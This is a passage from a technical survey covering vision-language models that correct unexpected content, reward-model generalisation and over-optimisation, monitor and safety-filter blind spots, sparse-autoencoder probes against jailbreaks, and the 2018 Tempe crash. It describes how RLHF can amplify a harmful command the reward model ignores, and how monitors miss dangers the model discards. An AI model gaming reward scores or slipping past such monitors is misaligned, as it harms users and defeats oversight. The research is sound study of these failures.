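The three tests use different images and questions, so the rising scores in the last column don't prove that models have improved. Vo and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Grok-4 did about as badly on their test as older models. On CounterCount, larger models did better in most open families. The best open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), beat both closed models. One of those closed models, Claude Sonnet 5, had the highest score on normal images, so a good score there doesn't mean a model is counting.

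Vankadaru and DuTell tested the newest models in these studies, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on the pictures with unexpected objects. All three were less likely to give the answer that matched the image when it was blurred or noisy. They gave that answer 83–91% of the time when the picture was cropped to the unexpected object, but only 30–51% of the time with a random crop of the same size. They can evidently name the object when it fills the picture. These results come from degraded and cropped images, so they don't show how the three models would do on CounterCount.

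Strong language skills don't make this behaviour inevitable, since some models avoid it on particular tasks. Gemini-3-Flash didn't restore any scrambled English words in Lee and colleagues' test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped looking for a trick in most of the altered riddles.

### When correction helps

Restoring the usual word is useful when a document was damaged after it was written. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested OCR systems on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. The pages survive as black-and-white microfilm scans with heavy noise, and a reader wants the words that were on the original paper.

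Qwen 3.6, a general vision-language model using reasoning, got 1.7% of characters wrong on the median page, compared with 5.7% for docTR, the best traditional program. Its median word error rate was 5%, while no traditional program did better than 22%. But Qwen's mean character error rate was 11.2%, slightly worse than docTR's 10.2%, because it failed badly on a few pages.

The same use of context also introduced errors that a historian would care about. The models corrected some of the original typists' spelling mistakes, replaced the names of people and countries with different ones, and added names to lists. Many of the replaced names were clearly legible in the scan. Where a region was unreadable, most models wrote plausible words even though the prompt told them to mark it as illegible. A wrong name changes only a few characters, so it hardly affects the error rate, but the mistake matters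 because these archives serve as evidence in human rights investigations.

How well a model corrects a transcript also depends on whether it can check the image. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026) gave models a picture of a handwritten line along with another program's poor transcript, and found that this helped, but only under some conditions. It cites earlier work on German city directories in which correction with the image beat correction from text alone and left fewer than 1% of characters wrong. In *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), a model had to correct transcripts without the image. In the worst case, Arabic text first transcribed by DeepSeek-OCR, the correcting model made 2,821 of 3,197 lines worse.

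## How does a reward model score something it has never seen?

When a vision-language model calls an eagle a parrot, someone can check the word against the picture, but a reward model outputs only a numerical score that estimates how much people would like a given response to a prompt. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, which may then produce responses unlike any in the reward model's training data.

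### Learning from pairs of responses

To collect training data, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

where *r* is the score. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training makes people's actual choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

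The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the scores would fit the data equally well if a constant were added to every score for a prompt. A score of 7 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores for the same prompt.

Most reward models are language models with a new last layer, a *linear head*, which multiplies each of the network's internal features by a weight and adds up the results. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, calculated how training on one pair changes the score of some other response if only these weights can change:

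change in score = ηg · ⟨h, h(chosen) − h(rejected)⟩

Here *h* stands for a response's features, the angle brackets mean multiplying matching features and adding the products, and η and *g* are positive numbers that set the step size. If a feature has the same value in both responses of every training pair, the difference is always zero and the feature's weight keeps its starting value. This is a simplification, because real training usually changes the features too.

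### A harm that leaves the score unchanged

Suppose a reward model's score is 2 × correctness + tone. Two responses explain how to free up disk space, and both get 1 for correctness and 1 for tone. The second also includes a command that uploads the user's files to a stranger. If no training pair contained anything similar and the command doesn't affect the score, both responses score 3, and the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 50%.

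That 50% doesn't reflect the difference between the two responses, much as two images that differ only in an MRI scanner's null space produce the same measurements. Two equally good responses would also get 50%, so the number can't serve as a warning. The reward model hasn't corrected anything, and anyone who reads the response can still see the command.

A real reward model has thousands of features, and the language model it is built on may have learned enough about computers to detect the danger. The example applies to harms that the reward model doesn't detect, or detects but gives no weight.

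### How the score steers another model

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n* sampling, in which a chatbot writes *n* responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train the chatbot itself to maximise

average score − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the chatbot during training and π₀ is its starting version. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of its responses have moved from where they started, and λ sets the penalty for moving them. The ideal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/λ), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

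In the disk-space example, if the two responses score equally, training doesn't change how common the harmful one is relative to the harmless one. But suppose the harmful response is slightly friendlier and gets 1.5 for tone, which puts it half a point ahead. The predicted preference for it rises only to 62%, but with λ = 0.1 the ideal solution multiplies its relative frequency by exp(5), or about 150. Training can therefore make a harm that the score ignores more common if it comes with something that the score rewards.

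### A default score

Some reward models give scores closer to one typical value as inputs become less familiar. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score correct answers 1 and incorrect answers 0. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the underlying language model, Llama 2 7B, did poorly on it before this training.

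They built two training sets. In both, half of the familiar examples were correct. The unfamiliar examples were all correct in the first set and all incorrect in the second. As new questions became less familiar, the scores from the model trained on the first set moved toward 1, and those from the model trained on the second moved toward 0, whether or not the answers were right. The default score therefore came from the unfamiliar training examples. By contrast, the networks described earlier that revert to a constant answer fall back on an average over all their training data. A middling default would require a mix of high and low scores among the unfamiliar examples.

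A high default score is more harmful than a low one, because it rewards a chatbot for inventing things that the reward model can't check. The researchers tested this on biographies and on plot summaries of books and films. They trained one reward model on responses by GPT-3.5, a stronger language model that could write accurately about subjects unfamiliar to Llama 2. This reward model learned to score unfamiliar content much too high. They trained another on Llama 2's own responses, which contained more errors on unfamiliar subjects, so it learned to give unfamiliar content low scores.

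| Training method | True facts, biographies | True facts, plots |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference texts | 47% | 45% |
| RLHF with the overestimating reward model | 53% | 54% |
| RLHF with the cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two RLHF models produced about the same number of true facts, so the cautious reward model helped mainly by reducing false ones. The same automated fact-checker labelled the training data and measured the results, so the gains may partly reflect its errors.

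### A high score for familiar features

A bad response can also score well because it shares features with good ones. Eisenstein and colleagues give a real example of a long reply that several reward models rated highly even though it didn't answer the user. In their experiments, chatbots trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Models that summarised text became too wordy when trained for quality and too brief when trained for factual accuracy. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys similar cases, including language models that padded mathematical solutions with correct but unnecessary steps.

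The Bradley–Terry loss does little to prevent this. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) note in *SoliReward*, a paper on reward models for generated video, that the loss doesn't constrain how scores vary among good examples. Suppose a rejected video scores 0 and two approved ones score 3 and 9. The model ranks both approved videos above the rejected one with at least 95% confidence, so the loss is small. If the 9 comes from an irrelevant visual feature, the loss won't correct it, and a video generator trained on the scores will learn to produce that feature.

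Lian and colleagues therefore added pairs of approved videos and labelled them as ties. The loss on such a pair is about 3.0 when the scores differ by 6 points, compared with 0.69 when they are equal. Adding these pairs brought the scores of approved videos closer together, but it would not help with a feature that all the approved videos share.

### Scattered scores

The training data may also leave the score of an unfamiliar response undetermined. If the weight on a new feature stays at its random starting value, one reward model might add a point for that feature while another subtracts one.

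Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained reward models that predict a mean and a spread for each score. They used arithmetic problems as a stand-in for unfamiliar data. The predicted spread was much larger on these problems than on familiar data, and three models trained with different random seeds also disagreed more on them. But they chose arithmetic because language models are bad at it, so the result may reflect difficulty as much as unfamiliarity.

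Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks and several model sizes, combining five random seeds for the initial language training with five for the training on preferences. On familiar data, the 25 models' accuracies typically differed by about one percentage point or less. Yet two models whose initial training used different seeds usually disagreed about which of 16 responses was best. This is only weak evidence of scatter, since several of the 16 may have been about equally good. The models' rankings of a chatbot's summaries also agreed less and less during RLHF, which is better evidence, although the summaries may have become more alike and so harder to rank.

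Reward models disagree somewhat even on ordinary data. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) compares ten reward models trained under identical conditions, with scores from 1 to 20. On the preferred responses in a standard benchmark, the median variance was between 3.8 and 5.1, a standard deviation of about 2 points. Part of this variance comes from constant offsets in the scores, which cancel when you compare two responses. The variance of the score difference between preferred and rejected responses averaged only 2.37 on chat and 0.09 on reasoning. An engineer who uses disagreement to detect unfamiliar responses should therefore measure it on score differences and compare it with the disagreement on familiar data.

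### Accuracy on changed prompts and responses

Researchers usually measure a reward model's accuracy as the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred response a higher score, so guessing gets 50%. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a reward model on English texts and their summaries, then translated one or both into French, Spanish or German:

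| Prompt | Response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Translating the responses removed about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing, while translating the prompts removed about 9%. In their survey, Liu and colleagues write that replacing words at random caused the drop to 65.7%, but that figure comes from the translations.

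LeVine and colleagues ran a separate test in which they inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. When they changed about 15% of the words, the results resembled those for translation. With light changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. With heavy changes, confidence fell too, so the scores for the two responses moved closer together, as they would if both were approaching a default. Heavy changes also make it unclear which response a person would prefer, so the accuracy figures for those changes mean little.

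Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than the researchers expected. The model's score therefore seems to depend largely on the response and not the prompt, which would help explain how a polished reply to the wrong question can score well.

High benchmark accuracy doesn't guarantee that a reward model will be good at choosing responses. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, had a correlation between −0.4 and 0.4 with success at best-of-n sampling. They also compare *generative* reward models, which write a critique before giving a score, with models that only give a score. In one comparison, a program used each type of model to pick one of 32 answers to physics questions outside the models' training data. It picked a correct answer about 73% of the time with a generative reward model and 64% with a score-only model built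 on the same language model, though writing a critique for every answer takes more computing time.

### Reward models inside language models

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The chatbot then contains an *implicit* reward model, with the score

r = β ln(π(response) / π₀(response))

where β is a constant. A response scores highly if training has made it more probable. An *explicit* reward model, with its own linear head, can use the same data and the same underlying language model.

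Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, explicit models did better in more than 90% of comparisons. Implicit models were less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at worst.

Razin and colleagues traced the gap to the implicit models' reliance on exact wording. They trained explicit and implicit models to prefer a few sentences expressing agreement over a few expressing disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit models ranked every pair of paraphrases correctly, while the implicit ones got only about 2% right, far worse than guessing. One reason is that the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, so training that makes "yes" more probable at the start of a reply has to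 make other words less probable, possibly including "absolutely". The explicit models instead score features of the whole response, which are similar for sentences with similar meanings.

Some researchers had suggested another explanation, that an implicit model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle whose solution is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model recognized correct routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, although it couldn't produce any.

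Explicit models don't always generalise better, as the researchers found with six language models:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics test | 98.8% | 51.5% |
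| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models trained on chat did worse than implicit ones on mathematics and code, and the researchers leave the reason open. After training on mathematics, both kinds were 97% accurate on problems similar to those in training but close to guessing on chat and code.

### Why training finds the errors

Suppose a reward model is perfect except for one response in 1,000, which gets an undeserved score higher than any other. A test on randomly chosen responses would hardly detect the problem. Best-of-16 sampling has a 1.6% chance of selecting one of these responses. With 1,000 candidates, the chance is 63%. Reinforcement learning can select them even more often, because each one that earns a high score becomes more likely in the next round.

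Researchers call the resulting loss of quality *over-optimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which the researchers used to train smaller *proxy* reward models. They then optimised a chatbot against a proxy and tracked the gold score. At first both scores rose, but eventually the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting chatbot, the gold score followed

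best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers worked out this formula from samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Ordinary noise explains part of the gap between proxy and true scores, because the highest proxy scores are partly due to errors that happened to raise them. But if the noise is Gaussian and independent of quality, a higher proxy score still means a higher true score on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that the observed fall in true scores must have another cause, such as a different kind of noise or a proxy that stops tracking quality in unusual responses.

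Larger proxies and more preference data reduced over-optimisation. A larger chatbot did not over-optimise noticeably more than a smaller one. The KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Since the judge was itself a reward model, the study doesn't show how soon people would notice the decline.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge. Training without a separate reward model therefore doesn't avoid over-optimisation. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not stop it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposes a law grounded in information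 theory. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

### What an ensemble can and can't fix

An *ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models, for example by taking their average or median. A more cautious version subtracts the standard deviation from the average, so a response scores lower when the models disagree about it.

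Suppose each member's error has a part *b* that all members share and an independent part with standard deviation *s*. The expected squared error of the average of *m* members is

b² + s²/m

With *b* = 1 and *s* = 2, the error is 5 for one member, 1.8 for five and 1.04 for a hundred, and it never falls below 1 however many members are added. The members' disagreement depends only on *s*, so it doesn't measure the shared error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for the chatbot. As an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the chatbot trained on it converges to the one that the biased average favours.

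In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles of five reward models resisted over-optimisation better than single models did. They worked best when the members differed in their initial language training, since models that shared this training tended to overrate the same responses. But no ensemble eliminated the problem. Even the most varied members had learned from the same preference data and the same large collection of web text. If longer answers usually won in those preference pairs, every member could learn to reward length.

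In the disk-space example, an ensemble could flag the harmful response if its members happened to give the upload command different weights. If the command doesn't affect any of their scores, they all give the response a 3 and their disagreement is zero.

### Filtering out uncertain scores

Lou and colleagues tested whether a chatbot learns better when developers ignore uncertain scores. A chatbot trained on all the pairs their reward model had ranked did poorly and sometimes got worse. One trained on only the least uncertain half did better than a chatbot trained with a closely matched reward model. In a separate RLHF experiment without a penalty for uncertain responses, the trained chatbot beat its starting version in 60.2% of comparisons. It won more often when a penalty was added. A moderate penalty worked better than a strict one, which left too few responses to learn from. GPT-4 judged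 these comparisons, so a preference it shared with the reward model could have raised the results.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) penalises disagreement among ten reward models during training. The resulting chatbots' rewards varied less than those of chatbots trained the usual way. This makes training more predictable, but the rewards can still be systematically wrong.

An uncertainty estimate is useful only if it is larger when the score is less reliable. *RewardUQ* (2026) therefore proposes evaluating reward models on both their accuracy and the upper and lower bounds they give for each score. The bounds should match how often people prefer one response to another. Preference data can test this only for the kinds of response they contain, so the evaluation could miss bounds that are too narrow for a new kind of harm.

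## When does a monitor inherit the model's blindness?

If a harm doesn't affect the score of any reward model in an ensemble, disagreement among the models can't reveal it. A monitor that reads only another model's output can fail in the same way, because when that model turns a dangerous input into an ordinary output, the monitor has nothing unusual to detect.

### A limit that training can't remove

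Suppose a model gives the same output in 100 different situations, 90 of them safe and 10 dangerous. A monitor that reads only this output can't tell them apart. It can let them all through and miss the 10 dangers, or block them all and stop the 90 safe ones too. Blocking at random doesn't help. If the monitor blocks 30% of the time, on average it catches three dangers and stops 27 safe situations, which is still nine safe situations stopped for every danger caught. Blocking everything is worthwhile only if missing a danger is more than nine times as bad as stopping a safe situation.

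The general rule is the *data processing inequality*, a standard result in information theory:

I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; X)

Here *S* is whether the situation is dangerous, *X* is the raw input, and *Z* is anything calculated from *X* alone. The mutual information *I* measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. In the example, an input that fully identified the dangers would provide 0.47 bits about *S*, which is the total uncertainty when the risk is 10%. The shared output provides no information about *S*, and no further calculation on that output can recover it.

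*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) applies the same reasoning to robots. If an encoder compresses the camera images of two situations into the same numbers, any monitor that reads only those numbers and the robot's planned action must judge a given action the same way in both. A second encoder can help if the first discarded a difference between the images, but not if the images were identical, just as better software can't recover a detail in an MRI scan's null space.

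### Where to connect the monitor

A monitor that reads the raw input has access to information that the model discards. If the camera images of the 10 dangerous situations look different from those of the other 90, the monitor could in principle catch all 10 without blocking anything else. But it has no information about what the model did with the input, so it may raise an alarm about an odd image that the model handled correctly.

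A monitor that reads both the input and the output can compare them, as factory inspection systems compare a photograph with its reconstruction. In principle, it is at least as good as a monitor that reads only one, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help.

Engineers can also attach a monitor partway through a network. In Vo and colleagues' counting experiment, the image encoder's output still contained the right number of legs when the full models gave the wrong count. A monitor at that point could have used information missing from the final answer.

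### A danger zone missing from the predictions

A *world model* predicts what a robot will observe after an action, so engineers can test actions before the robot takes them. In a common design, an encoder turns camera images into a *latent state*, a list of numbers that describes the scene. Another network predicts the next latent state from the current one and a proposed action. A classifier trained on labelled examples then estimates whether the predicted state is a failure, such as a collision.

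A *safety filter* uses these predictions to allow or replace the robot's actions. It gives each latent state *z* a safety value

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

where ℓ(z) is negative if *z* is a failure and z′ is the predicted state after action *a*. A negative value means that the robot will eventually fail whatever it does. If a proposed action leads to a state whose value is too low, the filter substitutes a safer action.

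Because the formula uses the best available action, a single overoptimistic prediction can hide a danger. Suppose the robot has not failed yet, so ℓ(z) = 1, and its three possible actions all lead to states with a value of −1. The current state's correct safety value is then −1. If the world model wrongly predicts that one action leads to a state with a value of +1, the current state also gets +1, and the filter does not intervene.

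In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) produced this kind of error with a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The training data included no drives into one of the two danger zones. When the researchers had the world model predict a drive into that zone, the predicted car jumped to a safe place. The state after the jump looked ordinary, so a monitor that checked only that state would probably not have raised an alarm.

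Their filter, UNISafe, also uses the action and the state before it. An ensemble of small networks predicts the next latent state, each giving a mean and a spread. UNISafe measures their disagreement as

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where *H* is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. The subtraction removes uncertainty that all members attribute to noise. For example, if two members predict values 1 unit apart, *u* is 0.68 when both expect noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, but only 0.12 when both expect a standard deviation of 1. If their predictions are identical, *u* is zero however noisy they expect the outcome to be. When *u* exceeds a threshold calibrated on familiar data, UNISafe treats the predicted step as a failure.

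In another test with the car, the world model learned from 1,000 safe drives and no failures. The researchers knew the car's true equations of motion, so they could calculate which states were really unsafe, including those from which the car could no longer avoid a failure. They then compared filters that used different warning signals:

| Warning signal | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised | Drives without a failure |
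|---|---|---|---|
| How unusual the predicted state is | 56% | 99% | 64% |
| How unusual the state and action are together | 87% | 98% | 77% |
| Disagreement, including noise | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| Disagreement, noise removed (UNISafe) | 95% | 93% | 97% |

Including the action accounts for most of the improvement in recognising unsafe states. A car heading into the zone is an unusual combination of state and action, even if the predicted result looks ordinary. This test favours all such signals, though, because every dangerous situation in it was also missing from the training data. A filter that treats unfamiliar situations as failures would also refuse harmless ones.

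Measuring uncertainty helped less when the training data covered more of the unsafe states. In a version with a circular obstacle, the researchers added random drives, some of which hit it, to 1,000 expert ones. With 50 random drives, LatentSafe, an ordinary filter, judged 30% of unsafe states to be safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe, which measures uncertainty. With 500 or more, the two filters were equally accurate.

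### Pulling blocks from a stack

Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a simulated robot arm that had to pull out the middle block of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each filter supervised the same controller from 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
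| UNISafe, noise not removed | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe reduced failures by a third compared with LatentSafe, but it replaced about five times as many actions and left more tasks unfinished. The version that didn't separate disagreement from noise had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe, but it succeeded less often than the robot with no filter.

An ordinary filter can also increase failures. With a different controller, trained to imitate successful examples, the arm failed in 44% of runs without a filter and 51% with LatentSafe. UNISafe reduced the failure rate to 15%, but 28% of its runs were unfinished.

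On a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had knocked over a Jenga tower. The tower fell in 82% of replays with LatentSafe and 8% with UNISafe. This is good evidence that UNISafe can interrupt a sequence known to be bad, but weaker evidence about normal operation, because the recorded commands stay the same when the filter changes the robot's course.

### When every predictor is wrong in the same way

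UNISafe's predictors can share an error, as the reward models in an ensemble can. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested UNISafe on a simulated car that suddenly travelled 1.5 times as fast as in training when it entered a slippery zone. The ensemble members had all learned the normal speed, so they kept making similar predictions. Their disagreement was about the same inside the zone as outside it and stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed.

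ACoFi, another safety filter, also failed to prevent a crash. It compares its estimate of an action's safety value with a second estimate based on what happens one step later. Both estimates depended on what the filter had learned from the same inaccurate world model, so they could agree and still be wrong.

Cao and Bansal's own filter compares the latent state inferred from each new camera image with the one the world model predicted. If the model predicted that the car would move 10 cm and it moved 15 cm, the 5 cm error shows up after one step. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius around its next prediction, then acts on the lowest safety value it finds within that radius. For example, a predicted state might have a value of 0.6, well above an intervention threshold of 0.15, but the filter still intervenes if another state within the radius has a value of 0.05. In the slippery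 zone, the errors rose quickly enough for the filter to steer the car away from the obstacle.

UNISafe had the opposite problem when a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the researchers changed the time steps or delayed the camera images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but raised so many alarms that the arm often stalled. Under these changes, Cao and Bansal's filter succeeded most often and failed far less often than LatentSafe or ACoFi.

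They also ran 480 tests on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, both their filter and UNISafe prevented many of the failures. When the camera images arrived late, the best of the other filters rescued only half as many throws as theirs. They suspect the delayed images still looked familiar, so the ensemble's predictions differed little.

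Waiting for the next observation gives the filter new information, so the limit on reprocessing old outputs doesn't apply. But the filter can react only after the prediction has started to go wrong, which may be too late if the first bad action can't be undone. The comparison between predicted and inferred states also depends on the encoder. If the encoder discards an obstacle from every image, the two states can match perfectly while the robot drives into the obstacle.

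### Measuring needless refusals

A filter can prevent every accident by refusing every action, so its failure rate alone isn't enough to judge it. Mootz and colleagues measure how many safe actions a filter has to refuse because the encoder doesn't distinguish them from dangerous ones. Encoders almost never produce exactly the same numbers twice, so the researchers group similar latent states and actions. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose group contains at least one dangerous action.

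Suppose the earlier example also includes 810 safe situations in groups without any dangers. The overlap is then 90/900, or 10%. A filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least that share of the safe situations to catch every danger.

The researchers tested this with a simulated ball moving through a maze, where a block appeared in a different place in each run. The camera images showed the block, but the ball's position and speed did not reveal it. They compared three designs. One used the world model's existing latent state, another added safety labels to the world model's training, and the last used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They set each filter's threshold so that it would miss about 2% of all dangerous actions:

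| Encoder | Overlap | Dangers from the block missed | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The overall miss rate of 2% did not reflect a large difference in how well the filters detected the block. To test detection directly, the researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and dangerous in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The filter with the separate encoder made the right decision for both scenes in 86% of pairs.

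Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision. The separate encoder reduced collisions to about 7% of runs without reducing the number of goals reached. These results come from one maze and one world model, and the final test had only 150 runs per filter. The overlap also depends on how finely the researchers divide the latent states. With twice as many divisions, it fell to 37% for the separate encoder and about 80–85% for the other two.

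More information doesn't guarantee a better monitor. The researchers also trained a classifier on the ball's exact position and velocity and the block's exact position, which contain everything needed to judge a proposed action. At the same threshold setting, it refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the filter that used the separate encoder. The data processing inequality limits how good the best possible monitor can be, but a trained monitor can fall short of that limit if it doesn't learn to use its inputs well.

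### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Monitors for language models can also read an incomplete version of what the model has processed. As a language model reads text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rewrites each list as a combination of a few learned features, which ideally correspond to recognisable concepts:

activations = reconstruction from features + error term

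The reconstruction and the error term together contain everything in the original activations, so a monitor that reads only the features misses whatever is in the error term.

Researchers often judge an SAE by the share of the activations' variance that its reconstruction explains. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that an SAE can score well on this measure despite a large error. Their SAEs for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but about 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction because a few activations were extremely large. The SAEs reproduced that direction almost perfectly and failed to explain 33% of the variance in the other directions. Those directions contained only about 0.1% of the total variance, so the error left only about 0.04% of the total unexplained.

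Across the models tested, the SAEs left 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced this error by about a third for Qwen, but by less than 5% for the other models.

The dominant direction also affected which features seemed important. For GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in another SAE trained from a different random start. A monitor built on such features could therefore depend on the random start used to train its SAE.

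Variance measures how large the missing part is but not whether it matters for safety. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a 2025 post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives more direct evidence. The researchers trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of activations, to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They then tested the probes on new kinds of *jailbreak*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

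*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* reports that probes trained on the original activations were almost perfect, even on new jailbreaks, while probes trained only on the SAE reconstruction did significantly worse. A probe using about 20 SAE features worked on familiar prompts but was distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap with probes on the original activations.

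The reconstruction was therefore missing some information useful for detecting harmful intent, or at least made it harder for a linear probe to use. The problem became clear only when the probe was tested on prompts that differed from the familiar ones.

The contents of the error term are less clear. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits it into a part that a linear formula can predict from the activations and a remainder. SAEs trained on the remainder reconstructed it less well, and the features they found were less interpretable. The paper suggests that the remainder may contain fewer features left to learn. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which studies SAEs trained for a particular subject area, hypothesises that much of the error consists of linear features that the SAE has not learned. If so, larger or more specialised SAEs could recover some of it.

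Good reconstruction doesn't prove that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may have a different structure, so the 9% figure can't be applied directly to language models. A monitor's designers still need to test whether it detects the harm itself.

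### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving group struck and killed a woman as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains how the car's software processed what its sensors had detected.

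The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
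| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Those positions could have shown that she was moving across the road. The software also treated unknown objects as stationary, and it didn't assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

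The software in this case did detect an object and sometimes labelled it unknown, unlike a denoiser that erases an anomaly. It missed the danger in the next step, when it turned the changing labels into predicted paths. A monitor that used only the latest path would have detected no risk of collision until shortly before the crash. One that also tracked the raw positions, or just counted the label changes, could have warned earlier.

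Other design decisions then delayed the response. When the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second to prevent sudden stops after false alarms, and it didn't alert the operator during that time. Both before and after that second, avoiding the crash would have taken harder braking than Uber's limits allowed, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before impact.

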